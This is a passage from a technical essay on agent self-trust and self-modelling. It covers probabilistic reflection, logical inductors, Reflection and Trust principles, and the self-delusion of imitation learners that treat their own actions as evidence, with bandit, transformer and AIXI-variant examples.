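An agent could also try to state its self-trust in terms of probabilities. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. A draft paper by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász shows that such a language can nevertheless describe its own probabilities, as MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) The probabilities obey a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

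if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

If the system's credence in rain is 0.8, it is certain that this credence lies between 0.79 and 0.81, and also between 0.799 and 0.801. The same holds for any interval around 0.8, however narrow, but the principle doesn't require the system to be certain that its credence is exactly 0.8.

That small gap lets the system assign a credence to Caie's sentence, "my credence in this sentence is below 0.5". His argument still rules out every credence above or below 0.5, but no longer rules out 0.5 itself. The system knows this credence to any number of decimal places, but considers it equally likely to be below 0.5 or at least 0.5. Löb's proof fails for a similar reason, even if belief means a credence of 1. Lines 4 and 8 require an agent that is certain of k to be certain that it is certain, but this system need only be certain that its credence in k is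 above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on.

*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, to analyse sentences such as "this sentence is probably true". In arithmetic, Löb's theorem implies that a sentence asserting its own provability is provable. If "probably" means a credence above 0.5, the reflection principle alone allows a credence of 0, 0.5 or 1 in "this sentence is probably true", so a system can trust itself about the sentence without having to believe it.

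As *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* points out, the proof that such probabilities exist uses a fixed-point theorem and doesn't show how to compute them. *How to express self-referential probability* argues for making introspection safe in a different way, by stating the introspection principle with a truth predicate. An agent must then be certain of a statement about its own credence if that statement is true. If some self-referential sentences in the language are neither true nor false, the principle doesn't constrain the agent's credence in them.

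### Why the system cannot believe its own principle

The reflection principle describes the system from outside. A coherent system that satisfies the principle cannot assign it any positive probability. The principle would be more useful if the system could assign it even a small probability, because the system might then become more confident of it by conditioning.

Let E be the statement, in the system's own language, that it is coherent and that the reflection principle holds for all its credences. Let G be the sentence "my credence in 'if E, then G' is below 1". The proof shows that a positive credence in E leads to a contradiction:

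1. Suppose E and G are both true. By G, the system's credence in "if E, then G" is below 1. By E, it is certain of this, which means that it is certain of G. It must then also be certain of "if E, then G", which contradicts G. So E implies that G is false, and since the system can follow this proof, it is certain of that implication.
2. Now suppose the system's credence in E is 0.1. It is certain that G is false if E is true, so its credence in "E, and not G" is 0.1. Its credence in "if E, then G" is therefore 0.9.
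3. Since 0.9 is below 1, the reflection principle makes the system certain that this credence is below 1. That is what G states, so its credence in G is 1. But from step 2 its credence in not-G is at least 0.1.

The same argument rules out any credence in E above zero, so a coherent system that satisfies the principle must be certain that E is false, even though E is true. Such a system can know each of its credences to within any margin of error it chooses and still be certain of a false general statement about itself.

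### What logical inductors learn about themselves

Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, give computable versions of similar results. Each day, a logical inductor assigns a credence to every sentence and treats these credences as market prices. By definition, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. If the inductor kept making the same kind of mistake about itself, a trader could exploit it, so such mistakes must eventually disappear.

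The introspection theorem makes this precise. Take any easily generated series of sentences, one for each day, and an interval for each sentence. If the inductor's credence in day n's sentence is inside its interval by at least a small margin, then on that day the inductor assigns a probability above 1 − ε to that credence being inside. If the credence is outside the interval by at least the margin, that probability is below ε. Both the margin and ε depend on the day and shrink to zero over time. For sentences of the form "today's credence in this sentence is below 0.5", the credences converge to 0.5.

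Roughly, by the self-trust theorem, the inductor's present credence in φ, given that its credence in φ on some later day will be above p, is at least about p. The theorem uses a soft threshold, which counts a future credence only partly when it is just above p. With a sharp threshold, sentences about the inductor's own credences could make the rule fail.

Both theorems describe what happens in the limit. They do not bound the errors at any particular time, and changing a logical inductor's credences on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A greenhouse controller could therefore misjudge its own credences every day for ten years without violating either theorem, so its designers would need such a bound from elsewhere.

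### Trusting one's future credences

Van Fraassen's Reflection principle is an exact requirement to trust one's future credences:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

Here P₀ is the agent's present credence function and P₁ is its later one. The principle requires the agent to treat its later self as an expert, so its present credence in A must equal the expected value of its later credence in A.

Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, collects cases where following Reflection seems to be a mistake. In David Christensen's example, someone is about to take a drug that will give her a credence of 0.99 that she can fly by flapping her arms. According to Reflection, she should have that credence now. In William Talbott's example, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will later forget what he ate and remember only that he has spaghetti for dinner 10 percent of the time. According to Reflection,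 he should now have a credence of 0.1 that he is eating spaghetti. The same problem can arise without memory loss. Frank Arntzenius imagines a traveller who will remember a mountain road whichever way he went, because monks would replace any memories of the sea route. While he is on the mountain road, he is certain that he is on it, but he knows that when he arrives he will be unsure which way he came.

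In each case, the agent expects its future credence to differ from the result of conditioning on what it learns. Briggs shows that Reflection follows from the probability axioms if the agent is certain that it will update by conditioning and that whatever it learns will be true. The proof also assumes that the agent knows its present credences, can learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive things, and is certain that conditioning is the right way to update.

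An agent that expects some bias can correct for it. If D is the amount by which it expects a future credence of r to exceed what its evidence will support, then

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

Suppose you are 90 percent sure that a magician called Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and if he doesn't know, he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, he is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. So your present credence in heads, conditional on your becoming certain of heads, should be 0.95, and D is 0.05. The axioms guarantee the formula for D as Briggs defines it. The formula is useful because it divides a difficult judgement into easier ones, as Bayes' rule does.

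### Incoherence and self-doubt

Van Fraassen argued for Reflection by showing that an agent that violates it can be led into a sure loss. Suppose the controller's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.5. It knows that a faulty software update tonight has a 0.5 probability of raising this credence to 0.9, whatever the weather, and that otherwise the credence will stay the same. Today it agrees to sell a bookmaker, for 50 euros, a ticket that pays 100 euros if it rains. The sale goes through only if the update raises its credence. The controller also bets 20 euros at even odds that the update will raise its credence. If its credence rises to 0.9, it will pay 90 euros tomorrow for a ticket with the same payout. It therefore loses 20 euros whether or not its credence rises.

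| Gain or loss in euros | Credence rises, rain | Credence rises, dry | Credence stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ticket on rain, sold for 50 | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Even bet that the credence will rise | +20 | +20 | −20 |
| Ordinary ticket on rain, bought for 90 | +10 | −90 | no purchase |
| Total | −20 | −20 | −20 |

The controller loses 20 euros in every case, but it should not raise its credence in rain because of a software fault. Christensen concluded that an agent's rationality can't be judged from bets made at different times, since changing one's mind is no worse than disagreeing with another person. Briggs disagrees, because an agent needs some coherence over time to plan, and a similar argument from sure losses supports conditioning.

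Briggs's own answer distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Bets reveal incoherence if they lose money in every possible situation, including those in which the agent would not have made them. If the update leaves the controller's credence unchanged, the controller makes only the first two bets and loses 20 euros. But if the credence had risen and the day had been dry, those two bets would have made 70 euros. The controller would have lost money in that situation only because it would also have made the third bet. So the bets show that the controller suspects it may become incoherent, which Briggs calls self-doubt. If the update does raise its credence, the controller is incoherent over time, because it has changed its credence without learning anything about the weather.

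Briggs compares a person who believes both A and not-A with one who only believes that she does. The second person must be wrong about something, but her beliefs are not incoherent, and she may have good evidence that she believes both. An agent that expects to be drugged, to forget things or to update wrongly is right to doubt its future credences. The controller should keep its credence of 0.5 and, if it can, refuse the update or the bets.

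### Doubting one's present reasoning

An agent can also have reason to doubt the reasoning it is doing now. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) imagines proving a theorem, checking the proof several times, and then learning that someone has been putting a drug in people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99 percent of people who take it. They don't notice the effect on their reasoning, but their palms sweat, and his are sweating.

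Let M be the claim that a mistake has led the agent to believe T falsely. M entails that T is false, so if he gives M a credence of 0.2, his credence in T can be at most 0.8. But the probability axioms require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. If T is a logical truth and he has made no mistake, he must either be incoherent or ignore good evidence that he may have made one.

He could reply that his proof of T also proves that M is false. Christensen answers that he could give this reply no matter how strong the evidence of a mistake was. Even someone who is immune to the drug, and whose proof is correct, would be irrational to dismiss the warning. Christensen concludes that the rational ideal of coherence can conflict with the rational ideal of respecting evidence about one's own fallibility. A logical inductor only partly avoids this conflict. It can have a credence below 1 in a theorem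 that it has not yet proved, but it assumes that the proofs it receives are correct.

The conflict is easier to manage when the agent doubts how well it has judged ordinary evidence. Dorst, in *Evidence*, calls an agent modest if it is uncertain which credences its evidence warrants. From here on, let P stand for the warranted credences, whatever they are. If the agent has to defer to them exactly, it should satisfy

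P(A | P(A) = t) = t

This has the same form as Self-Respect, and exact deference again leaves no room for doubt. In Dorst's example, you and your colleague Imani both know that one of you has the credences that the evidence warrants. Imani is certain that she is the one, while you give each of you a probability of 0.5. Suppose that the warranted credence in "Imani is the one" is 0.5. You have that credence and she does not, so on this supposition you must be the one, and your credence that it is Imani should be 0, but the principle requires it to be 0.5.

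Learning what the evidence warrants can itself be new evidence, so an agent that defers exactly to the old credence ignores what it has just learned. Dorst proves that in any model where exact deference holds throughout, the agent must be certain that a rational agent would have no doubt about what its evidence warrants.

### A weaker principle

Dorst's replacement is called Trust. In its simplest form, it states that

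P(A | P(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

Under Trust, an agent that learns its evidence warrants a credence of at least 0.7 in A should then have a credence of at least 0.7 in A. The full principle requires this whatever else the agent has learned. Trust sets a lower limit, whereas Reflection sets an exact value, so under Trust the agent's credence may be higher than the number it learned.

Suppose the controller has a picture of the sky and is unsure how strongly the picture supports rain. On wet days the picture warrants a credence of 0.9 in rain, and on dry days it warrants 0.2. The controller knows this and has the warranted credences, but it isn't certain which credences are warranted.

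| | Wet day | Dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Credence that 0.9 is warranted | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Credence that 0.2 is warranted | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose that on a wet day the controller learns that the warranted credence in rain is 0.9. That happens only on wet days, so its credence in rain should rise to 1. This violates Reflection, which would keep its credence at 0.9.

The controller still satisfies Trust. If it learns that the warranted credence in rain is at least some threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.9, it can infer that the day is wet, and its credence in rain becomes 1. If the threshold is 0.2 or less, it learns nothing new, and its credence in rain, which is 0.9 or 0.2, already meets the threshold. The same reasoning works for dry weather, where the warranted credence is 0.1 on wet days and 0.8 on dry ones. Anything else it could learn in this model would settle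 whether the day is wet, so the full principle holds too.

Trust fails if the evidence is systematically misleading. Suppose the picture warranted a credence of 0.1 in rain on wet days and 0.9 on dry ones. The controller would know that whenever it ought to be confident of rain, the day was dry, and it would lose every even-odds bet it made by following its warranted credences. Elga's rule allows this case, because it requires only that the controller adopt the credences warranted by what it has learned about its evidence. Dorst takes this as a reason to prefer Trust, which also requires a high warranted credence in a claim to be a sign that the claim is true.

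Trust limits how much an agent can doubt that its firm opinions are warranted. If an agent should be at least 0.9 confident that it should be at least 0.9 confident of rain, its credence in rain must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If its credence in rain should be 0.1, it can give a probability of at most one ninth to the claim that a credence of 0.9 or more is warranted.

Dorst also connects Trust with the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 argument that an agent should never expect to do worse by using free evidence. Dorst proves that an agent that may doubt its own judgement meets this requirement only if it satisfies Trust, and that in a wide class of models Trust is also sufficient. Trust gives less protection against self-deception than the average-credence theorem did, but it still rules out the worst case, the guaranteed increases in credence that Gallow called deliberate self-delusion.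 The agent in Zollman and Dorst's coin example satisfies Trust, although she expects her credence in heads to rise on average. But she cannot be certain that it will reach 0.9 whether or not the coin lands heads, because Trust would then require her credence to be 0.9 already.

The principle has two controversial consequences. First, an agent that should be certain of A should also be certain that it should be certain of A. Second, an agent should be certain that its evidence warrants certainty only in truths. Together, these make Löb's theorem apply again to any agent that can form a sentence like k about the certainties its evidence warrants, so such an agent cannot consistently satisfy Trust about every sentence. Dorst's models avoid the problem because, like Hintikka's, they need not contain such sentences.

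### Whether the two levels may come apart

Philosophers disagree about how closely an agent's opinions must match its opinions about what it should think. They use the term epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for weakness of will, for believing something while also believing that one shouldn't. Declan Smithies and Michael Titelbaum, among others, hold that a rational agent is certain of what it should think, so the two kinds of opinion can never conflict. Timothy Williamson and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio allow them to differ greatly. Others, including Christensen, Elga and Dorst, look for a principle that allows doubt about what one should think but limits the mismatch.

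Dorst's argument for the intermediate position starts from disagreement. Suppose you and a colleague look at the same two spoons, and you are confident that the top one is longer but she is not. You know that you both have the same evidence. If you were certain that it warranted your confidence, you could conclude that she had misjudged it and ignore her. If your opinion about the spoons need not depend on your opinion about the evidence, you could come to think your confidence unwarranted and still keep it. Dorst thinks you should become less confident, which requires that you have some doubt about what the evidence warrants and that this doubt affect your opinion about the spoons. The argument will not persuade Titelbaum, who thinks that a person who has judged the evidence correctly need not give way to someone who has not.

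An earlier paper, *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Dorst 2018), defends a mild form of akrasia, using its own thesis as the example. Dorst is confident of the thesis because he has arguments for it, but similar arguments have misled him in the past. In his model, his credence in the thesis is 0.7. He thinks it 0.75 likely that the warranted credence is 0.7, and 0.25 likely that it is 0.6. The credence he expects to be warranted is therefore 0.675, slightly lower than the one he has. Dorst argues that if it can be rational to be uncertain about what one should think, one's credence cannot always match the credence one expects to be warranted. Trust permits this small gap, but it rules out being confident of "this is true, but I should not be confident of it".

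Whether larger gaps are ever rational depends partly on what an agent can know about its own evidence. Williamson's example of a clock without marks can be simplified and applied to the greenhouse. Suppose the marks on the roof-angle dial have worn off, and the controller can tell where the pointer is only to within one position. If the pointer is at 20, the evidence leaves 19, 20 and 21 equally likely, so it warrants a credence of two thirds that the position is odd. If the pointer is at 21, the evidence leaves 20, 21 and 22 equally likely, and the warranted credence is only one third. The controller can work this out in advance, so it can be certain that its evidence will favour the wrong answer about whether the position is odd. If it bets one euro at even odds on the favoured answer, it will always lose, so it would do better not to bet.

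Those who think a rational agent's beliefs can conflict with its beliefs about what it should believe can accept this as a result of using an imperfect instrument. Dorst argues that no theory of rationality should allow it, because an agent would then have no reason to follow its evidence. Trust rules out the case through its requirement about certainty. When the pointer is at 20, the controller should be certain that the pointer is not at 22. But the pointer might be at 21, where the controller should not be certain of this, so the controller isn't certain that it should be certain.

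The mismatch can last only if the controller cannot read its own credences from storage, or doubts that they are the ones the dial warrants. Otherwise, it could see that they are centred on 20 and infer that the pointer is at 20, and the mismatch would disappear.

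## Taking one's own actions as evidence

An agent that can't read its credences from storage can infer them from its actions, but those actions are much less reliable evidence about the world. For example, the controller deludes itself when it closes its roof to test the motor and then counts the closed roof as a sign of rain. If growers close their roofs on 90 percent of wet days and 10 percent of dry days, this mistake raises the controller's credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.9. In *Shaking the foundations*, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind explain how a system that learns to predict experts and then acts on its predictions, as language models do, comes to make this mistake.

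### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. A model learns from many records of the expert's choices, but the records leave out what the expert knew. It correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It imitates the expert by opening each box with probability 0.5, and it happens to pick box 1. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize and a the number of the chosen box. If the model conditions on its own choice as it would on the expert's, then

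P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The model is now certain that it will find the prize, and it would have been just as certain after picking box 2. A random choice reveals nothing about what is in the boxes, so the model should treat it as an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as "do":

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 0.5

In the records, the position of the prize caused the expert's choice, so the choice was evidence of the position. Nothing connects the position to the model's choice. An intervention removes the causal link that leads into the action but keeps the links that lead out of it, so the model can still learn from what it finds when it opens the box. If o is what it finds, the two ways of updating are

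P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if the prize were in box θ. This factor is right for the expert and wrong for the model, which chooses each box with probability 0.5 wherever the prize is. If the model used its own probabilities here, the factor would be the same for both values of θ and would cancel out, and ordinary conditioning would also give 0.5. So the model's mistake is a false self-model, because it explains its own choice by knowledge that only the expert had.

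The two calculations also agree if the model can see where the prize is before it chooses. More generally, conditioning on an action and intervening on it give the same result when the agent takes the full state of the world into account and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome (*Outcome-Aware Agents*, 2026).

### Five arms

A longer example uses a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it with a probability of only 0.6, and each of the others with a probability of 0.1. The imitator knows all these numbers but not which arm is best, so it starts with a credence of 0.2 in each. Suppose it pulls arm 1. Under conditioning, its credence that arm 1 is best becomes

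(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

before the machine has paid anything, while under intervening it stays at 0.2. Suppose the arm then pays nothing. The credence is now

- under conditioning, (0.12 × 0.25) / (0.12 × 0.25 + 0.08 × 0.75) = 0.03 / 0.09 = 0.33
- under intervening, (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.65 = 0.08

The conditioning agent is more confident in arm 1 than it was at the start, even though the arm has just failed. If the agent keeps pulling arm 1 and the arm keeps failing, the gap widens.

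| Credence that arm 1 is best | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before any pull | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After one failed pull | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| After two failed pulls | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| After three failed pulls | 0.67 | 0.01 |

If the agent conditions on its own pulls, each pull multiplies the odds that the arm is best by 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. Each failure multiplies them by 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, so a failed pull still doubles the odds, and no outcome can lower them.

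Taking its own actions as evidence can trap an agent permanently in a false belief. Suppose arm 1 is best but the agent has become almost certain that arm 3 is. It then pulls arm 3 in about 60 percent of rounds and arm 1 in about 10 percent. Its odds on arm 3 over arm 1 grow by a geometric average of about two thirds per round if it conditions on its actions, and shrink by about a third if it treats them as interventions.

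Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. The conditioning agent pulled arm 3 in nineteen rounds of one run, winning five times, settled on arm 2 in another, and found the best arm in the third. The intervening agent tried more arms at first, but was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three runs. Six short runs can only illustrate the difference, and they look too uniform for the rule as stated. An imitator of this expert never pulls any arm with probability above 0.6, so eighteen consecutive pulls of arm 3, as in the first run, would have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Perhaps the expert used in these runs was less noisy than the one described.

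The intervening agent can choose its arm by drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current credences and acting as the expert would if that hypothesis were true. This is close to Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing exploration against reward. Under broad conditions, it leads the agent to eventually behave like the expert.

The difference between the methods is small when other evidence has already revealed the hidden cause. If an earlier clue has raised the agent's credence in arm 1 to 0.99, conditioning on a pull of arm 1 raises it only to 0.998. A greenhouse controller with a camera that shows the sky as well as the growers saw it would make only a small error by counting its closed roof as evidence. The error is large when the observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect better ones.

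### Training an agent to discount its own choices

A neural network trained on the expert's records gives only conditional probabilities, so it has no direct way to treat an action as an intervention. Ortega and colleagues propose to change the training instead, by a method they call counterfactual teaching. It needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available throughout. In each round:

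1. The agent predicts what the expert would do.
2. The agent draws its own action from that prediction, and the task continues from there.
3. The expert reveals what it would have done, and the agent receives a penalty that is larger the less probable it thought that action.
4. The agent predicts the result of its own action and receives an ordinary penalty for error.

The expert's action is then left out of the history. The agent drew its own action without knowing θ, so in these histories its past actions carry information about θ only through their results. A network that fits the histories therefore learns not to treat the actions themselves as evidence about θ. The proof shows that the average penalty in step 3 is smallest when the agent's prediction equals the probability of the expert's action, with all the agent's past actions treated as interventions. The proof assumes that the network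 can represent this prediction and that training finds it.

An older algorithm, DAgger, also collects corrections from an expert while a student acts, but it does so because the student's mistakes lead to situations the expert never encountered. A student that copied the expert perfectly would not need these corrections, but when information is hidden from the student, it needs them however good its network is.

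Recordings of the expert can't show what happens when the agent chooses differently. If the expert opened box 1 and the agent picks box 2, the recording doesn't contain the result, and any recording in which the expert opened box 2 comes from a game with the prize in box 2. Adding more recordings doesn't help. Designers also can't tell from the recordings whether the agent is wrong to treat its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. The recordings would look exactly the same if a host had secretly moved the prize into whichever box the expert was about to open, but then the agent's own choice would determine where the prize is, and the agent would be right to be certain. Designers therefore have to supply assumptions about what caused the expert's actions. Ortega and colleagues left open how to build such assumptions into this kind of training.

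*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) discusses this delusion together with a known fault in imitators that learn to drive. The imitator sees a dashboard light that comes on when the car brakes. In the records, the light often precedes more braking because the same hazard causes both, so the imitator learns to brake when the light is already on. Researchers also call this the latching problem, and the bandit agent that keeps pulling arm 3 has a similar problem.

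### Tests in trained models

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) produced the delusion in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network played a game in which a padlock opens when fifteen switches match a secret code. The first ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and the last five varied at random. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and needed to flip each wrong switch only once. The network could learn the first ten positions but had to guess the rest. After making its own guesses, it predicted that the lock would open as it had for the experts.

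The researchers measured the delusion by comparing the network's prediction that the lock would open with the true probability, with zero meaning no delusion. The measure was 1.39 after training on the experts and fell to 0.18 after further training on the network's own games, with its failures labelled as failures. The share of games the network solved rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent, so the further training mostly removed a false expectation of success and did not supply the missing part of the code.

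This remedy needs no expert during play, only the true results of the network's own actions. Companies that turn predictive models into assistants already train them further on their own outputs, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that such training may help partly because it corrects the delusion. Their evidence comes from a single artificial game built to produce the delusion. They also describe how it might look in a full-size language model. The model is asked who wrote a research paper and, being unsure, guesses "Maxwell". Its context now contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. People who write such statements usually know the author, so the model becomes more confident of its guess and builds on it.

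The same researchers describe a related mistake about the agent's own future behaviour. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, then makes each choice as often as winning players did. Among the random players, one in eight chooses three diamonds and wins, while one in four starts with a heart and wins. So the model starts with a diamond only one third of the time, although a diamond is the better choice.

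The model implicitly predicts that a player who starts with a diamond will win one time in four. That is true of the random players but not of the model, which always follows an opening diamond with two more and wins. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. In the terms used here, the model's self-ascribed policy differs from the one it acts on. If the model is repeatedly retrained on its own games, imitating the winners each time, the probability that it opens with a diamond rises from one third to one half, then two thirds, then four fifths, approaching 1. Douglas and colleagues prove a general version of this result for finite games.

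Their experiment with noughts and crosses only partly supports the result. Playing first against a random opponent, a network that imitated winners scored an average of 0.71, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two rounds of retraining raised this to 0.83. But the gap between the network's ordinary predictions and its play when aiming to win fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the gap disappears in the limit. Still, the better scores do not show that the network's self-model had improved.

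A language model would have to distinguish its own words from other people's before it could treat its own as interventions. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants do distinguish them to some extent. These models predict the next word more confidently when they read their own answer than when they read another model's answer to the same question. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion. Models trained only to predict text showed almost no difference. The finding doesn't settle whether assistants avoid the delusion. A model might be more confident after its own words because it is following a plan, which would be harmless, or because it takes the fact that it wrote something as evidence that the statement is true.

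### AIXI and joint AIXI

Theoretical work on ideal agents raises the same question about how an agent should model its own actions. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn to act in any computable environment, though no computer could carry out its full calculation. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, in a broad sense, and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment whose shortest description takes K bits has a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ. At each step AIXI takes the action with the highest expected future reward, receives a percept (an observation and a reward), and updates its weights by Bayes' rule.

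Because AIXI has no self-model, its hypotheses take actions as inputs and assign probabilities only to percepts. The factor P(a | θ) never appears, so AIXI cannot take its own actions as evidence about their hidden causes. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running her. A real machine, however, is part of the world it acts in, and its actions have causes in that world.

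The simplest way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Predicting actions brings back the factor P(a | θ), so a hypothesis gains weight whenever it predicts the agent's actions well, even if it predicts the environment no better than others do.

Wyeth and Hutter consider joint AIXI in one of the easiest possible environments, where each percept is a copy of the action just taken. An earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane implies that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI infinitely often gives the correct copy a probability that falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. The product of these probabilities, which is the probability of the whole series of correct copies, therefore shrinks to zero. AIXI doesn't have this problem, because "the percept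 copies the action" is one of its hypotheses, and that hypothesis keeps at least its original weight however the agent acts.

The failure depends on a feature of the universal distribution that joint AIXI uses. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the sequence ends. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the distribution is normalised, meaning that the probabilities are rescaled at each step to add up to 1, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment that never ends, whatever actions the agent takes. This includes the copying environment. Together, the two results imply that even without normalisation, joint AIXI learns that a wrong copy is very improbable, but it keeps wrongly expecting that the interaction may be about to stop. Whether normalisation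 also helps when percepts are partly random is an open question, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

Wyeth and Hutter emphasise that the negative result assumes an adversary who picks the agent's actions, and that the harmful sequences of actions are uncomputable. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so nobody has shown that it would fail in practice. They assume the worst because joint AIXI's behaviour is too complex to be among its own hypotheses, and they found no useful guarantee about what it would do.

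### Agents that contain themselves

One remedy is to enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes the agent. Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, make this possible. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a computer can't. A reflective oracle answers whether the probability that a program will produce a given output is above or below some threshold, even if the program consults the same oracle. If a program asks about its own output and does the opposite, the oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random when the probability equals the threshold. A coin toss gave the complacent heating rule a fixed point in the same way.

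A version of AIXI whose hypotheses have access to a reflective oracle can represent environments that contain agents like itself. A program can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, but there is no bound on how long this takes. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent, but note that it still describes an agent with unlimited computing power.

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has an explicit self-model. It keeps one set of credences about the environment, which it updates on percepts, and another about its own policy, which it updates on its actions. It chooses the action that is best given its prediction of how it will behave afterwards. If its real policy is among those it considers, and some further assumptions hold, it comes to perform as well as AIXI. Catt and colleagues did not prove that a suitable set of policies exists, but later work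 used reflective oracles to construct one.

Self-AIXI learns about itself from its actions, but not about hidden features of the environment, because it keeps its credences about the two separate. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves a condition under which such a separation is legitimate. Suppose an observer sees everything that passes between two interacting systems but not their internal states. If its beliefs about the two internal states are uncorrelated at the start, they stay uncorrelated. The prize example violates this condition because the expert's knowledge is correlated with the prize's location from the start. In the paper's experiments, transformers trained to predict pairs of such systems stored separate beliefs about each system, and the researchers could change the beliefs about one without disturbing those about the other. These transformers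 only predicted the systems' behaviour and never acted.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent should sometimes let its actions inform its beliefs about the world. Their embedded Bayesian agents assign credences to whole universes, each containing both the agent and its environment, and update these credences on percepts and on their own actions. The table compares all five designs.

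| Agent | Self-model | Can its own choice be evidence about the environment? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | None | No |
| AIXI with a reflective oracle | None, but its hypotheses include agents like itself | No |
| Self-AIXI | Separate credences about its own policy, which must include the real one | No |
| Joint AIXI | Part of one joint prediction, with its real behaviour not among the hypotheses | Yes |
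| Embedded Bayesian agent | Part of one set of hypotheses, which must include the real universe and so the agent itself | Yes |

An embedded agent could make the imitator's mistake in the example of the prize and the frog. Suppose it has a credence of 0.9 that it always chooses the box with the prize, as the expert does, and 0.1 that its choices are random. When it opens a box, it expects the prize with a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If it finds the frog, it rules out the first hypothesis and becomes certain that its choices are random. The imitator had no alternative hypothesis and gave the frog a probability of zero, so it can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs when it finds the frog.

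Meulemans and colleagues prove that an embedded agent's predictions, including those about its own actions, converge to the truth if it gives positive weight to the real universe. They call this condition a grain of truth. To plan for any policy, the agent must also give nonzero probability to every possible history, which they call a grain of uncertainty. Until its predictions converge, the agent can be wrong about what it will do. The version that plans furthest ahead doesn't use its predictions about its own actions when it chooses, so at first it may regularly do things it predicted it wouldn't do.

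The grain of truth is difficult to arrange because the agent's behaviour depends on its hypotheses. If designers add the agent's current policy to its hypotheses, the agent's plans change, and the hypotheses may not include the new policy. Designers need a set of hypotheses that already includes the policy the agent will follow when it uses that set. Meulemans and colleagues construct such sets with reflective oracles and with their own reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself.

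Their main argument for treating actions as evidence concerns agents that resemble each other, either because they have a common origin or because they found similar solutions to similar problems. In the extreme case, an agent plays one round of a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent starts with a credence of 0.5 that its copy will cooperate. If it treats its choice as an intervention, that credence stays at 0.5, so the expected score is 1.5 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If it conditions on its choice, it expects the copy to do the same, so the expected score is 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

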